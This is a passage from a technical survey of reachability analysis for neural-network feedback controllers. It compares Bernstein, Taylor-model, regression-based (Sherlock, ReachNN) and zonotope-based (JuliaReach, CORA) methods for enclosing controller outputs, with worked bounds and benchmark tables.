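| 4 | $\tfrac1{16}(1+x)^3(3-x)$ | $\tfrac3{16}$ | $\pm\tfrac3{32}$ |

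On $[-1, 1]$, order 3 gives the same polynomial as order 2. Whenever a sample point falls on the kink, raising the order by one changes nothing. Every even order on $[-1, 1]$ has a sample point at zero, so every odd order above 1 repeats the polynomial of the order before it. On $[-1, 2]$, order 3 has a sample point at zero, so order 4 repeats its polynomial. Wang and colleagues cite a general theorem that the Bernstein polynomials of a convex function never rise when the order increases, so a higher order is never worse.

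For large orders, the coin tosses show how fast the remainder shrinks. At $x = 0$ on $[-1, 1]$ the coin is fair, and each sample point is the average of $k$ tosses that count as $1$ or $-1$. ReLU keeps the positive averages and sets the negative ones to zero, so $p_k(0)$ is the mean of what remains. The average of many tosses is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the mean of its positive part is about $0.4/\sqrt{k}$. The remainder is half of this, or about

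$$\pm\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Halving the remainder therefore requires four times the order. A remainder of $0.001$ would require order 40,000, whereas the best polynomials reach it at a degree of about 140. Even at order 2, the Bernstein remainder is $\tfrac18$, twice the $\tfrac1{16}$ of the best quadratic, and it doesn't fall below $\tfrac1{16}$ until order 10.

They can still be the better choice inside a network. Consider again the neuron with

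$$z = -0.05 + 0.4x + 0.1x^2 \pm 0.006, \qquad x \in [-1, 1],$$

whose weighted sum lies in $[-0.456, 0.456]$. The order-2 rule gives the polynomial $0.057 + 0.5z + 0.548z^2$ with a remainder of $\pm 0.057$. The next table shows what is left after composition, when the tool keeps terms in $x$ up to degree 2 or up to degree 4.

| Approximation of ReLU | Its own error | Remainder, degree 2 kept | Remainder, degree 4 kept |
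|---|---|---|---|
| Best line | 0.114 | $\pm 0.117$ | $\pm 0.117$ |
| Bernstein, order 2 | 0.057 | $[-0.107, 0.112]$ | $\pm 0.063$ |
| Best quadratic | 0.0285 | $[-0.125, 0.136]$ | $\pm 0.0375$ |

When the tool keeps only terms up to degree 2, the Bernstein polynomial gives the narrowest remainder of the three. The best quadratic is twice as accurate on its own, but its $x^2$ coefficient is twice as large, so the $x^3$ and $x^4$ terms that the tool drops add twice as much to the remainder.

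### Choosing after composition

The same effect occurs with smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh, which have both a Taylor polynomial and a Bernstein polynomial. Choosing the one with the smaller error is not always best. Huang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the more accurate of two Taylor models does not stay more accurate after composition with another Taylor model. They call the question of whether it does the accuracy preservation problem.

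Both of their Taylor models enclose the sigmoid:

$$0.5 + 0.25x - 0.02083x^3 + [-0.00008,\ 0.00019],$$
$$0.5 + 0.24855x - 0.004583x^3 \pm 0.00024.$$

The first model is the third-order Taylor polynomial about zero, and its remainder is a little over half as wide as the second's. The input is $x = 0.1y - 0.1y^2 \pm 0.1$ with $y$ in $[-1, 1]$. After composition at order 3, Huang and colleagues report a remainder of about $\pm 0.047$ for the first model and $\pm 0.025$ for the second, so the less accurate model has the smaller remainder after composition.

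The figure of $\pm 0.047$ is probably a mistake. The input's error of $0.1$, multiplied by the coefficient $0.25$, contributes $0.025$. The cubic term and the model's remainder add less than $0.001$, for a total of about $\pm 0.026$. The second model is still better, but only by about 2 per cent.

In this example, the input's remainder is hundreds of times larger than the error of either approximation, so the result depends mainly on how much each polynomial magnifies that remainder. The second polynomial magnifies it less because its coefficients are smaller. The ReLU neuron above shows the same effect more clearly, because the order of the two quadratics reverses there by a wide margin.

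POLAR therefore computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein approximation for each neuron with a smooth activation, composes each with the neuron's input, and keeps the result with the smaller remainder. This doubles the work at each of these neurons, but the extra polynomials have only one variable and take little computation to construct.

Huang and colleagues measured how often POLAR selects the Bernstein polynomial on a quadrotor with twelve state variables. The quadrotor's sigmoid controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, so 50 control steps involve 9,600 activations. Symbolic remainders are a separate technique for slowing the growth of errors. In the runs that finished without them, POLAR selected the Bernstein polynomial for between 3.6 and 9.7 per cent of activations. With symbolic remainders, the share fell to between 0 and 4.8 per cent.

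These few cases sometimes decided whether the analysis finished. At order 2, with an initial set of radius 0.1, POLAR failed before step 50 when it used Taylor polynomials alone. When it could also choose Bernstein polynomials, it completed all 50 steps and used them for 9.7 per cent of the activations. At order 3 both versions finished, and allowing Bernstein polynomials narrowed the final remainder of the altitude only from 0.0018 to 0.0017. For the largest initial set, with radius 0.4, POLAR finished only at order 4 and with both techniques switched on.

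Huang and colleagues attribute the low share to the error bounds. On a narrow range the two polynomials are about equally accurate, but the derivative gives a tighter bound than the samples do. For example, on $[-0.456, 0.456]$ the sigmoid's order-2 Bernstein polynomial is wrong by at most about $0.0007$, and its second-order Taylor polynomial by $0.0019$. But with 100 samples, the term $L(b-a)/m$ adds $0.0023$ to the Bernstein polynomial's proven bound, bringing it to about $0.003$, while the derivative-based bound for the Taylor polynomial is $0.002$. With 1,000 samples the Bernstein bound would fall to about $0.001$, but it would take ten times as much computation.

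### Two polynomials instead of one

A Taylor model surrounds its polynomial with a band of constant height. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr et al., 2022) lets the height vary by enclosing each neuron between two polynomials, one above and one below. For ReLU, the upper polynomial is the Bernstein polynomial $p$ and the lower one is $p - p(0)$. At a single neuron this is the same band as in POLAR-Express, but the two methods differ in the steps that follow.

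BERN-NN carries both polynomials through the network separately.

1. To compute an upper bound on a weighted sum, it combines the upper polynomials of neurons with positive weights and the lower polynomials of neurons with negative weights. For the lower bound it does the reverse.
2. It bounds the range of the weighted sum.
3. It constructs the upper and lower polynomials for ReLU on that range.
4. It substitutes the upper bound of the weighted sum into the upper polynomial, and the lower bound into the lower polynomial. The result is sound because ReLU never decreases, so a larger input cannot give a smaller output.

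BERN-NN gets its range bounds from another property of Bernstein's formula. Any polynomial of degree at most $k$ has the same form as $p_k$, with coefficients in place of the values $f(x_i)$. The polynomial is a weighted average of these coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. For instance, $x - x^2$ on $[0, 1]$ has the coefficients $0$, $\tfrac12$ and $0$, which give the bound $[0, 0.5]$. The true range is $[0, 0.25]$, and bounding the two terms separately gave $[-1, 1]$.

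The main drawback of BERN-NN is the high degree of its polynomials. It keeps the high-order terms that Taylor model arithmetic truncates, so the degree multiplies at every layer. With order 2 at each ReLU, a network with five hidden layers produces polynomials of degree 32 in each input. For the five inputs of the cruise controller, each polynomial would have $33^5$, or about 39 million, coefficients, compared with 210 in a Taylor model of order 4 in six variables. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues run the calculation on graphics processors. They can also replace the polynomials with linear bounds every few layers, which keeps the degree down but loses precision.

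To show the benefit at one neuron, they compare the area between the upper and lower bounds of ReLU on $[-6, 10]$. They report 80 for the triangle, an older enclosure, and 37.5, 28.1 and 16.9 for Bernstein polynomials of orders 2, 3 and 8. But the triangle between ReLU and the straight line above it has an area of 30, which is smaller than the order 2 area and only slightly larger than the order 3 area. The figure of 80 comes from using $y = 0$ as the lower bound. A tool that needs a single straight line as its lower bound could use $y = x$ instead, which gives an area of 48.

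Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues then compare whole networks, using the ReLU controllers from six of POLAR's benchmarks. They measure tightness by the average distance between the upper and lower bounds. BERN-NN had the tightest bounds on five of the six. On the sixth, the bounds from alpha-CROWN, a tool that propagates linear bounds, were tighter. POLAR's bounds were between 5 and 23 times as wide as BERN-NN's. POLAR was faster on all six, however, taking 0.2 to 5.5 seconds, while BERN-NN took 0.8 to 42.

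The comparison puts POLAR at a disadvantage because the inputs ranged over boxes with radii from 1 to 3, whereas a typical initial set in these benchmarks has a radius of about 0.05. On such wide boxes, truncated terms quickly inflate the remainder of a Taylor model, as Neumaier warned. The result is weak evidence of how POLAR performs on the much smaller sets that occur during a control loop.

### A better lower bound and less memory

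The weak point of BERN-NN's enclosure is the lower polynomial. On $[-1, 1]$ it falls to $-\tfrac14$ at the left end, where ReLU is zero. Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, in *BERN-NN-IBF*, replace it by the quadratic below ReLU that leaves the smallest area between the two. They require a quadratic $q$ that does not curve downwards and does not exceed ReLU at $a$, $0$ and $b$, and they prove that it then stays below ReLU on the whole range. The area depends linearly on the coefficients of $q$, so the optimum is one of three candidates:

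- $q(x) = 0$, which is best when the negative part of the range is more than twice as long as the positive part;
- $q(x) = x$, which is best when it is less than half as long;
- $q(x) = x(x-a)/(b-a)$, which is best in between and equals ReLU at $a$, $0$ and $b$.

On $[-1, 1]$ the new lower bound is $\tfrac12(x^2 + x)$. Together with the order-2 upper bound, it reduces the area of the band from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac13$. On $[-6, 10]$ the area falls from 37.5 to 26.7, so a quadratic enclosure is now smaller than the triangle.

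The upper bound could also be tighter. The polynomial $\tfrac18 + \tfrac12x + \tfrac12x^2$ never falls below ReLU on $[-1, 1]$, although Fatnassi and colleagues describe the Bernstein polynomial as the tightest upper bound. Its largest gap is $\tfrac18$, compared with $\tfrac14$ for the Bernstein polynomial of the same order.

Their second change is meant to save memory. BERN-NN stores every coefficient in a table with one dimension per input, so the table grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The new tool stores each term of the polynomial as a list of one-variable factors. A polynomial of degree 4 in each of ten inputs has $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, coefficients in the full table. If the polynomial has only 1,000 terms, the factors take up 50,000 numbers. The saving disappears if the number of terms itself grows exponentially, which Fatnassi and colleagues say did not happen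 in their experiments.

They tested both tools on random networks with five layers and 25 neurons per hidden layer. With 10 gigabytes of memory, BERN-NN ran out at six inputs, while the new tool could handle 25. With 20 gigabytes, the limits were eight and 47 inputs.

The next table shows their results for the six control benchmarks, again averaged over boxes with radii from 1 to 3. Each number is the width of the output range divided by the volume of the input box, and smaller is better. SIA (symbolic interval analysis) is a fast method based on linear bounds.

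| Benchmark | SIA | alpha-CROWN | BERN-NN | BERN-NN-IBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | 3.64 | **1.44** | 1.72 |
| 2 | 9.79 | **8.57** | 9.63 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 1.03 | **0.74** | 1.11 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 8.55 | 15.87 | 8.92 | **7.16** |
| 5 | 53.4 | 77.7 | 54.8 | **42.7** |
| 6 | 2.80 | 3.26 | 3.45 | **2.14** |

Fatnassi and colleagues write that BERN-NN-IBF "invariably" gave the most accurate bounds, but their figures support this on only three of the six benchmarks. BERN-NN-IBF was faster than BERN-NN on all six and faster than alpha-CROWN on all but the fifth, where it took 7.7 seconds and alpha-CROWN took 2.9.

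BERN-NN also does worse here than in the first paper, where it beat SIA on every benchmark. This may be because the first paper averages the distance between the bounds at each input, which favors a function enclosure, while the second measures only the total output range. The first measure is more informative for a controller in a loop.

Both papers test networks without a plant. A tool could use such a pair of polynomials in a Taylor-model flowpipe by taking their average as the polynomial and half the largest distance between them as the remainder. This would lose some of the advantage of the new lower bound, because on $[-1, 1]$ the bounds are still $\tfrac14$ apart at the kink. The remainder for a single neuron would therefore be $\pm\tfrac18$, the same as with the rule in POLAR-Express.

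## Fitting one polynomial to the whole controller

A tool that encloses a network neuron by neuron adds error at every unstable ReLU, even where the kinks cancel, as they do in $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$. End-to-end methods instead evaluate the whole controller at a few points and fit a polynomial to the results, without expanding individual neurons. In this example, fitting a line gives $z$ exactly. At each control step, these methods do the following.

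1. Enclose the current states in a box.
2. Evaluate the network at points in the box and construct a polynomial $g$ from the values.
3. Find a bound $\varepsilon$ on the difference between $g$ and the network over the whole box.
4. Substitute the Taylor model of the current state into $g$ and add $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$.

The result is a Taylor model of the control input in terms of $x_0$, which the flowpipe computation can use as before. The hard part is bounding the error, because evaluating the network at finitely many points does not by itself limit its output between them. Sherlock and ReachNN, two tools from 2019, obtain this bound in different ways.

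### Sherlock: regression, then optimisation

*Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) samples points from the box, evaluates the network at each one and fits the polynomial to the results by least squares. Plain least squares often produced large coefficients, and bounding the error then took a lot of computation. The method therefore adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and it fits a linear polynomial before fitting quadratic terms to the residuals.

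Finding the largest gap between this polynomial and the network is an optimisation problem that combines polynomial terms with the on-off states of the ReLU neurons. Solvers cannot handle it even for tiny networks, so Sherlock splits the problem in two. It first approximates the polynomial by a piecewise-linear function, to within a chosen tolerance. It takes the polynomial's tangent at a sample point, enlarges a box around that point while the tangent stays within the tolerance, then moves on to the rest of the domain.

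Next it compares the piecewise-linear function with the network. Both now consist of straight pieces, so the comparison is a mixed-integer linear program, in which all formulas are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. If a neuron's input $z$ lies in $[-M, M]$, the standard encoding describes its output $y$ by

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le Mv, \quad y \le z + M(1-v), \qquad v \in \{0, 1\}.$$

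With $v = 1$ these constraints force $y = z$, and with $v = 0$ they force $y = 0$. Each piece of the piecewise-linear function also has a binary variable, and exactly one of these equals 1. Sherlock speeds up the search by following the network's gradient to a point where the gap is locally largest. The solver then only has to find a point with a slightly larger gap or prove that there is none. The final error bound is the solver's bound plus the tolerance.

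A single ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ shows how much each part contributes. With many evenly spread samples and no penalty, least squares gives approximately

$$g(x) = \tfrac{3}{32} + \tfrac12 x + \tfrac{15}{32}x^2,$$

and $\text{ReLU} - g$ lies between $-0.094$ and $0.040$. Half the width of this interval is $0.067$, close to the $0.0625$ of the best quadratic. Seven equal pieces are enough to follow $g$ to within $0.01$. The solver then finds a gap between $-0.094$ and $0.044$, and adding the tolerance gives a remainder of $[-0.104, 0.054]$. This is still narrower than the $\pm\tfrac18$ of the order-2 Bernstein rule.

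The method depends on ReLU because the constraints above describe ReLU exactly. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so no finite set of such constraints can describe it exactly. Dutta and colleagues point out that a tool could enclose other activations in piecewise-linear functions, but each neuron would then need more binary variables and would add error.

### What Sherlock achieved

For TORA, the cart with the rotating weight, Dutta and colleagues trained a ReLU controller with 300 neurons in three hidden layers. On a box with sides of $0.1$, regression gave a polynomial whose linear part is

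$$0.62 + 1.01x_0 + 0.54x_1 - 0.69x_2 - 2.1x_3.$$

No quadratic coefficient exceeds $0.0008$ in size, so the controller is close to linear there. The certified error was $0.0178$. The polynomial varies by about $0.43$ over the box, so a range enclosure would be at least 12 times as wide as the band around the polynomial.

From a smaller initial box, with sides of $0.01$, Flow\* combined with output ranges alone failed after two control steps, while the analysis with polynomials completed all 20. Dutta and colleagues ran the same comparison on ten benchmarks with two to four state variables. The range-based combination failed on all ten. The polynomial method took 7 to 57 seconds on nine of them and 18 minutes on the tenth, where Flow\* accounted for 98 per cent of the time. But for a controller with 500 neurons in two layers, bounding the network's error took 93 per cent of the time.

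They also computed flowpipes for a quadrotor with 17 state variables, from an initial box at most $0.01$ wide. A quadratic in 17 variables has only 171 coefficients, and each of its terms involves at most two variables. Sherlock can therefore approximate the polynomial piece by piece in low dimensions instead of dividing up a 17-dimensional box. Large initial sets remain difficult because a low-order polynomial fits the network poorly on them. Systems whose trajectories spread apart before they converge also remain difficult.

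### ReachNN: a Bernstein polynomial in several variables

Huang and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for sigmoid, tanh and mixtures of activations. ReachNN evaluates the network on a regular grid and builds a Bernstein polynomial from the values. Let $b_{i,d}(t)$ be the weight from the one-variable formula, the probability of $i$ heads in $d$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $t$. For a controller with $m$ inputs, each rescaled to $[0, 1]$, and degree $d_j$ in input $j$, the polynomial is

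$$B(x) = \sum_{i_1=0}^{d_1} \cdots \sum_{i_m=0}^{d_m} \kappa\!\left(\tfrac{i_1}{d_1}, \dots, \tfrac{i_m}{d_m}\right) b_{i_1,d_1}(x_1) \cdots b_{i_m,d_m}(x_m).$$

As with one variable, this is a weighted average of sampled values. At degree 1 in each input, it uses only the corners of the box. Take the controller $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ on $[-1, 1]^2$. Its value is 2 at the corner $(1, 1)$ and 0 at the other three, which gives

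$$g(x) = \tfrac12(1+x_1)(1+x_2).$$

The polynomial is never below the controller, and the gap is largest at the centre, where it is $\tfrac12$.

Huang and colleagues give two bounds on the error. The first needs no samples beyond those in the polynomial. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network and $w_j$ is the width of the box in direction $j$, the error is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{d_j}}\;\max_j w_j.$$

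In the example, $L = \sqrt2$ and both widths are 2, so the bound is 2, four times the true error. The bound shrinks slowly as the degree rises. For a network with $L = 10$ and two inputs of width $0.1$, using it to guarantee an error of at most $0.001$ would take degree 500,000 in each input.

The other bound is the several-variable form of the sampling rule that POLAR later used for single activations. ReachNN divides the box into a grid of cells, with $p_j$ cells along direction $j$, and compares the polynomial with the network at the centre $c$ of each cell. The bound is

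$$\max_{c}\,|g(c) - \kappa(c)| + L\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{w_j}{p_j}\right)^2}.$$

For $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, a 10-by-10 grid gives about $0.90$ and a 100-by-100 grid gives $0.54$.

The published proof assumes that $L$ is also a Lipschitz constant of the polynomial, which is true for one input but not always for several. For example, the function $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ on $[0, 1]^2$ has constant 1, but its polynomial of degree 1 in each variable has slope $\sqrt2$ at the origin along the diagonal. Each partial derivative of the polynomial is at most $L$ in absolute value, so the polynomial's Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{m}\,L$. Multiplying the second term of the bound by $(1+\sqrt{m})/2$ therefore repairs the proof. This factor is about $1.2$ for two inputs and $1.5$ for four.

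ReachNN computes $L$ layer by layer and multiplies the results, as described at the start, but it first bounds the range of each neuron's input. If every sigmoid in a layer receives an input between 2 and 4, the slope never exceeds $0.105$, and ReachNN uses that bound instead of the general maximum of $\tfrac14$. For a ReLU layer, it sets to zero the weights of neurons whose input cannot be positive.

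### How many samples the guarantee needs

To keep the second term of the sampling bound below a precision $\delta$, ReachNN uses

$$p_j = \left\lceil \frac{L\,w_j\sqrt{m}}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

points along direction $j$. The total is the product over all inputs. The table shows what this means for $L = 10$, widths of $0.1$ and a precision of $0.001$, on a machine that could make a billion comparisons per second.

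| Inputs | Points per axis | Points in all | Time per control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,415 | $2.0 \times 10^6$ | 0.002 seconds |
| 3 | 1,733 | $5.2 \times 10^9$ | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 2,000 | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 4.4 hours |
| 5 | 2,237 | $5.6 \times 10^{16}$ | 1.8 years |
| 6 | 2,450 | $2.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 6,900 years |

The cruise controller has five inputs, so accepting a coarser precision of $0.01$ would cut the number of points by a factor of 100,000. But the extra error goes into the remainder at every control step.

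The Lipschitz constant has the same effect on the number of samples as the precision. Huang and colleagues tried ReachNN on a ReLU controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables. The computed constant was $874.5$, and the error bound became too large at the tenth of 25 control steps. They then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the product of the norms of its weight matrices. The new network had a constant of $14.7$, and its enclosures were much tighter. At a fixed precision, this reduction cuts the number of samples for four inputs by a factor of about 12 million.

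### Results on the shared benchmarks

Huang and colleagues compared ReachNN with Sherlock and Verisig on six systems with two to four state variables. Each system had four controllers, one with ReLU, one with sigmoid, one with tanh and one with a mixture. ReachNN proved that the system reaches its target for 16 of the 24 controllers, including all six ReLU controllers and four of the six mixed ones. Neither of the other tools could analyse the mixed controllers.

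Sherlock proved the same six ReLU cases in far less time. The table also includes ReachNN\*, a faster version of ReachNN. Huang and colleagues tested ReachNN\* against Sherlock on a different machine for the POLAR paper.

| ReLU benchmark | State variables | ReachNN, 2019 | Sherlock, 2019 | ReachNN\*, POLAR paper | Sherlock, POLAR paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,184 s | 41 s | 29 s | 42 s |
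| 2 | 2 | 128 s | 3 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| 3 | 2 | 982 s | 139 s | 89 s | 143 s |
| 4 | 3 | 396 s | 19 s | 9 s | 21 s |
| 5 | 3 | 5,487 s | 12 s | 117 s | 15 s |
| 6 | 4 | 7,842 s | 33 s | 1,130 s | 35 s |

The results were more even for the smooth controllers. ReachNN and Verisig each proved six of the twelve, including two that the other failed to prove. On the four that both proved, Verisig took between 7 and 27 seconds and ReachNN took between 244 and 1,481.

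All eight of ReachNN's failures involved sigmoid or tanh, alone or mixed with ReLU. The results list three of them as "No" rather than "Unknown", but "No" cannot mean that the property is false, because Verisig proved it for two of the three. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to large approximation errors, but their figures only partly support this. On benchmark 5, the error bounds for all four controllers were between $0.0038$ and $0.0040$, yet only the ReLU controller passed. The four networks have different weights, and some may steer the system closer to the edge of the target.

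### Faster sampling and retrained controllers

The comparisons at different sample points are independent, so they are well suited to a graphics processor. Fan, Huang and colleagues ran them on one in ReachNN\* and reported speedups of 7 to 422 times. The 422-times speedup was for a sigmoid controller on benchmark 6, where both versions stopped at step 7 without a proof. In the published cases that ReachNN\* did prove, the speedup was 7 to about 120 times.

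Faster hardware helps little when a controller has many inputs. Comparing 100 times as many points allows a grid 10 times as fine with two inputs, but only about twice as fine with six. On benchmark 6, which has four inputs, ReachNN\* ran out of memory on the 16-gigabyte computer that Huang and colleagues used for the POLAR comparison, so they had to run it on one with 128 gigabytes. ReachNN\* also accepts only controllers with a single output.

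ReachNN\* can also retrain a controller automatically to lower its Lipschitz constant. Fan and colleagues added an obstacle to avoid to the two-state system with the mixed ReLU and tanh controller. Analyzing the original network took 12,718 seconds and was inconclusive. After retraining, the tool proved the property in 103 seconds. Retraining also led to proofs for the tanh controllers on benchmarks 1 and 2. It took about four minutes on average across the benchmarks.

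As with a controller retrained on smooth activations, these proofs cover only the new network. Its outputs are similar to the original's on the training data, but the difference elsewhere has no proven bound.

### What the tool gives up by ignoring the layers

ReachNN only needs to evaluate the network and have a valid Lipschitz constant for it, so it works with any activations for which such a constant exists. However, it cannot use any other information about the network. On benchmark 2, Huang and colleagues sampled the true error of the ReLU controller's polynomial over the initial box and found that it was around $10^{-12}$. This suggests that no neuron switches there and that the controller is linear on the box, apart from rounding. ReachNN's error bound for this controller was $0.0091$, almost all of it an allowance for possible error between the samples. A tool that checked the sign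 of each neuron's input over the box could have established that the controller was linear there without sampling.

Sherlock uses the structure of the network, and its guarantee comes from the optimisation rather than from the density of its samples. Wang and colleagues group it with ReachNN and write that end-to-end methods have to sample the input space and so cannot handle more than a few dimensions. This criticism applies to ReachNN, but Sherlock handled a 17-state quadrotor, at least for a very small initial set. Sherlock's worst case depends on the number of unstable neurons, since the solver may have to try exponentially many combinations of their binary variables.

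Wang and colleagues also say that layer-by-layer methods have superseded the end-to-end approach, and the published timings for reachability mostly support this. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), the developers of another tool, BBReach, found it up to 2,500 times as fast on one processor core as ReachNN\* on 32. Certifying a whole network through its Lipschitz constant is still useful for other purposes. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this method to guarantee that a network stays within a set distance of the optimisation-based controller it was trained to replace, so the original's safety and stability guarantees also apply to the network.

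## Using zonotopes or linear bounds inside the network

Since the flowpipe calculation accepts any valid enclosure of the control input, several tools keep Taylor models for the plant and use another representation inside the network. Researchers who verify networks in isolation had already developed representations that handle ReLU well, most of them linear. The drawback is that the tool has to convert between representations at every control step, and each conversion can lose part of the dependence between the control input and the state.

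### Zonotopes and the unstable neuron

A zonotope is a set of the form

$$Z = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \zeta_j\, g_j \;:\; \zeta_j \in [-1, 1] \Big\}.$$

The vector $c$ is its centre and the vectors $g_j$ are its generators. Each variable $\zeta_j$ moves the point along one generator, independently of the others. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon symmetric about its centre, and a box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes.

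A layer's weights and biases map a zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_j$ exactly to another zonotope, with centre $Wc + b$ and generators $Wg_j$, so only the activation function needs an approximation. The range of each coordinate can also be computed exactly. It extends in both directions from the centre by the sum of the generators' absolute values in that coordinate.

Suppose that a ReLU neuron's input $z$ lies in $[a, b]$ with $a < 0 < b$, and take a line of slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The difference $\text{ReLU}(z) - \lambda z$ equals $-\lambda a$ at the left end, $0$ at the kink and $(1-\lambda)b$ at the right end, with straight pieces in between. It therefore lies between $0$ and the larger of the two end values. This interval is narrowest when the end values are equal, which happens at $\lambda = b/(b-a)$. The difference then lies in $[0, -ab/(b-a)]$, and centring this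 interval gives

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \frac{b}{b-a}\,z + \mu + \mu\,\zeta_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ab}{2(b-a)},$$

for some $\zeta_{\text{new}}$ in $[-1, 1]$.

The line and the error radius, $\tfrac14$ on $[-1, 1]$, are the same as in the order-1 Bernstein model. But a plain Taylor model puts this error into the remainder interval, where it merges with every other error, whereas a zonotope gives it its own variable. Later layers can then add, subtract and cancel it like any other term.

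For example, let $h = \text{ReLU}(z)$ with $z$ in $[-1, 1]$. Two neurons in the next layer compute $0.5h + 1$ and $0.4h + 1$, which are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is their difference, $0.1h$. In the zonotope, the error terms from $h$ are $0.125\,\zeta_{\text{new}}$ and $0.1\,\zeta_{\text{new}}$ in the two neurons, and subtracting them leaves $0.025\,\zeta_{\text{new}}$ in the output. In a Taylor model, the remainders $\pm 0.125$ and $\pm 0.1$ add up to $\pm 0.225$, which is nine times as large.

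A neuron's error can cancel only when it reaches the output along several paths. In $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z)$, the two neurons have separate error variables, so on $[-1, 1]$ the zonotope still has an error of $\pm\tfrac12$, although the exact result is $z$. Each unstable neuron also adds a generator, so the cruise controller can add up to 100. A zonotope has flat faces, so it cannot follow a curved relationship as a polynomial can.

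The same construction works for smooth activations. The line's slope is the smaller of the activation's slopes at the two ends of the range, and the error is half the variation left after subtracting the line. For the sigmoid on $[-1, 1]$, this gives an error of about $0.034$, compared with $0.021$ from Taylor's theorem.

### JuliaReach: from Taylor model to zonotope and back

*Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) combines the two representations in the tool JuliaReach. At each control step, the algorithm does the following:

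1. Evaluate the Taylor model of the state at the sampling time and enclose it in a zonotope.
2. Pass the zonotope through the network with the relaxation above.
3. Reduce the output zonotope to a fixed number of generators and convert it to a Taylor model of the control input.
4. Place this next to the existing Taylor model of the state and compute the flowpipes up to the next sampling time.

The conversions use what Schilling and colleagues call a structured zonotope. In $n$ dimensions it has $2n$ generators, of which $n$ are arbitrary and $n$ are parallel to the axes, so it is the sum of a zonotope and a box. The linear terms of a Taylor model become the arbitrary generators. The tool bounds the nonlinear terms by intervals, adds the remainder, and stores the result in the box. Their example is the Taylor model

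$$p_1 = 1.7 - 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.6x_1^2, \qquad p_2 = 1.2 + 0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.6x_2^2$$

on $[-1, 1]^2$, with no remainder. Each squared term lies in $[0, 0.6]$, which is $0.3 \pm 0.3$. The zonotope therefore has centre $(2, 1.5)$, the generators $(-0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.8)$ from the linear terms, and the generators $(0.3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.3)$ from the squares.

Converting a structured zonotope to a Taylor model is exact. The arbitrary generators become linear terms and the box becomes the remainder, so the example becomes $2 - 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 \pm 0.3$ and $1.5 + 0.3x_1 + 0.8x_2 \pm 0.3$ again. A zonotope with more generators than a structured one generally has no exact counterpart. A simpler tool would enclose the zonotope in a box. In the example, the smallest such box has an area of $6.72$, compared with $4.84$ for the zonotope.

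Converting a Taylor model to a zonotope loses the link between a variable and its square. At $x_1 = 1$ the squared term contributes exactly $0.6$, but the zonotope allows any value from $0$ to $0.6$. The loss is limited because the zonotope serves only as input to the network. JuliaReach keeps the original Taylor model of the state and replaces only the part for the control inputs, so the state variables remain linked to one another from step to step.

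Converting the zonotope back to a Taylor model loses more information. The reduction merges many of the network's generators into a box, and the new Taylor model describes the control inputs with their own variables instead of the state's, so it loses how the inputs depend on the state. The structured zonotope keeps some of the relationships among several control inputs, but for a controller with one output it is just an interval. In the example from the start, where $u$ is always within $0.01$ of $x$, this method would again give $\pm 0.11$ for $x - u$. This loss supports Wang and colleagues, who class JuliaReach with the tools that enclose only ranges, even though it uses Taylor models for the plant. Schilling and colleagues write that their approach preserves most dependencies between control cycles, which is true of the dependencies among the state variables.

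The method was nevertheless precise enough for JuliaReach to become the first tool to analyse every problem in the 2021 round of the yearly competition. All the controllers used ReLU, and the problems had up to 12 state variables, five hidden layers and 500 hidden neurons. Two of them needed extra work:

- The unicycle is a vehicle with four state variables and two control inputs, and its controller has 500 neurons in one layer. It reaches its target only at the very end of the 10 seconds, so the proof has little room for error. From the full initial set, the enclosure fitted the target in three state variables and narrowly missed it in the fourth. After dividing the initial set into 24 pieces, Schilling and colleagues proved the property in 93 seconds.
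- TORA also needed heavy splitting, and the analysis took 34 minutes.

They attribute both cases to a coarse zonotope approximation. The missing dependence between input and state may also have contributed, since Sherlock, which passes a polynomial to the plant, proved the unicycle property without splitting.

JuliaReach does better when a controller has several outputs. On a double pendulum with two control inputs, Sherlock diverged after seven control steps even when Schilling and colleagues split each dimension of the initial set into 30,000 pieces, while JuliaReach completed all 20 steps without splitting. Sherlock requires a ReLU in the output layer, so they modified the controller for this test. The modified controller no longer meets its specification, and the comparison concerns only the size of the enclosures.

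### Polynomial zonotopes in CORA

A conversion loses nothing if there is none. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use a single representation for the network and the plant, and they built it into the tool CORA. A polynomial zonotope has two kinds of variables, all ranging over $[-1, 1]$. The dependent factors $\alpha_k$ can appear in any monomial, and the independent factors $\beta_j$ appear only linearly. One of their examples is the set of points

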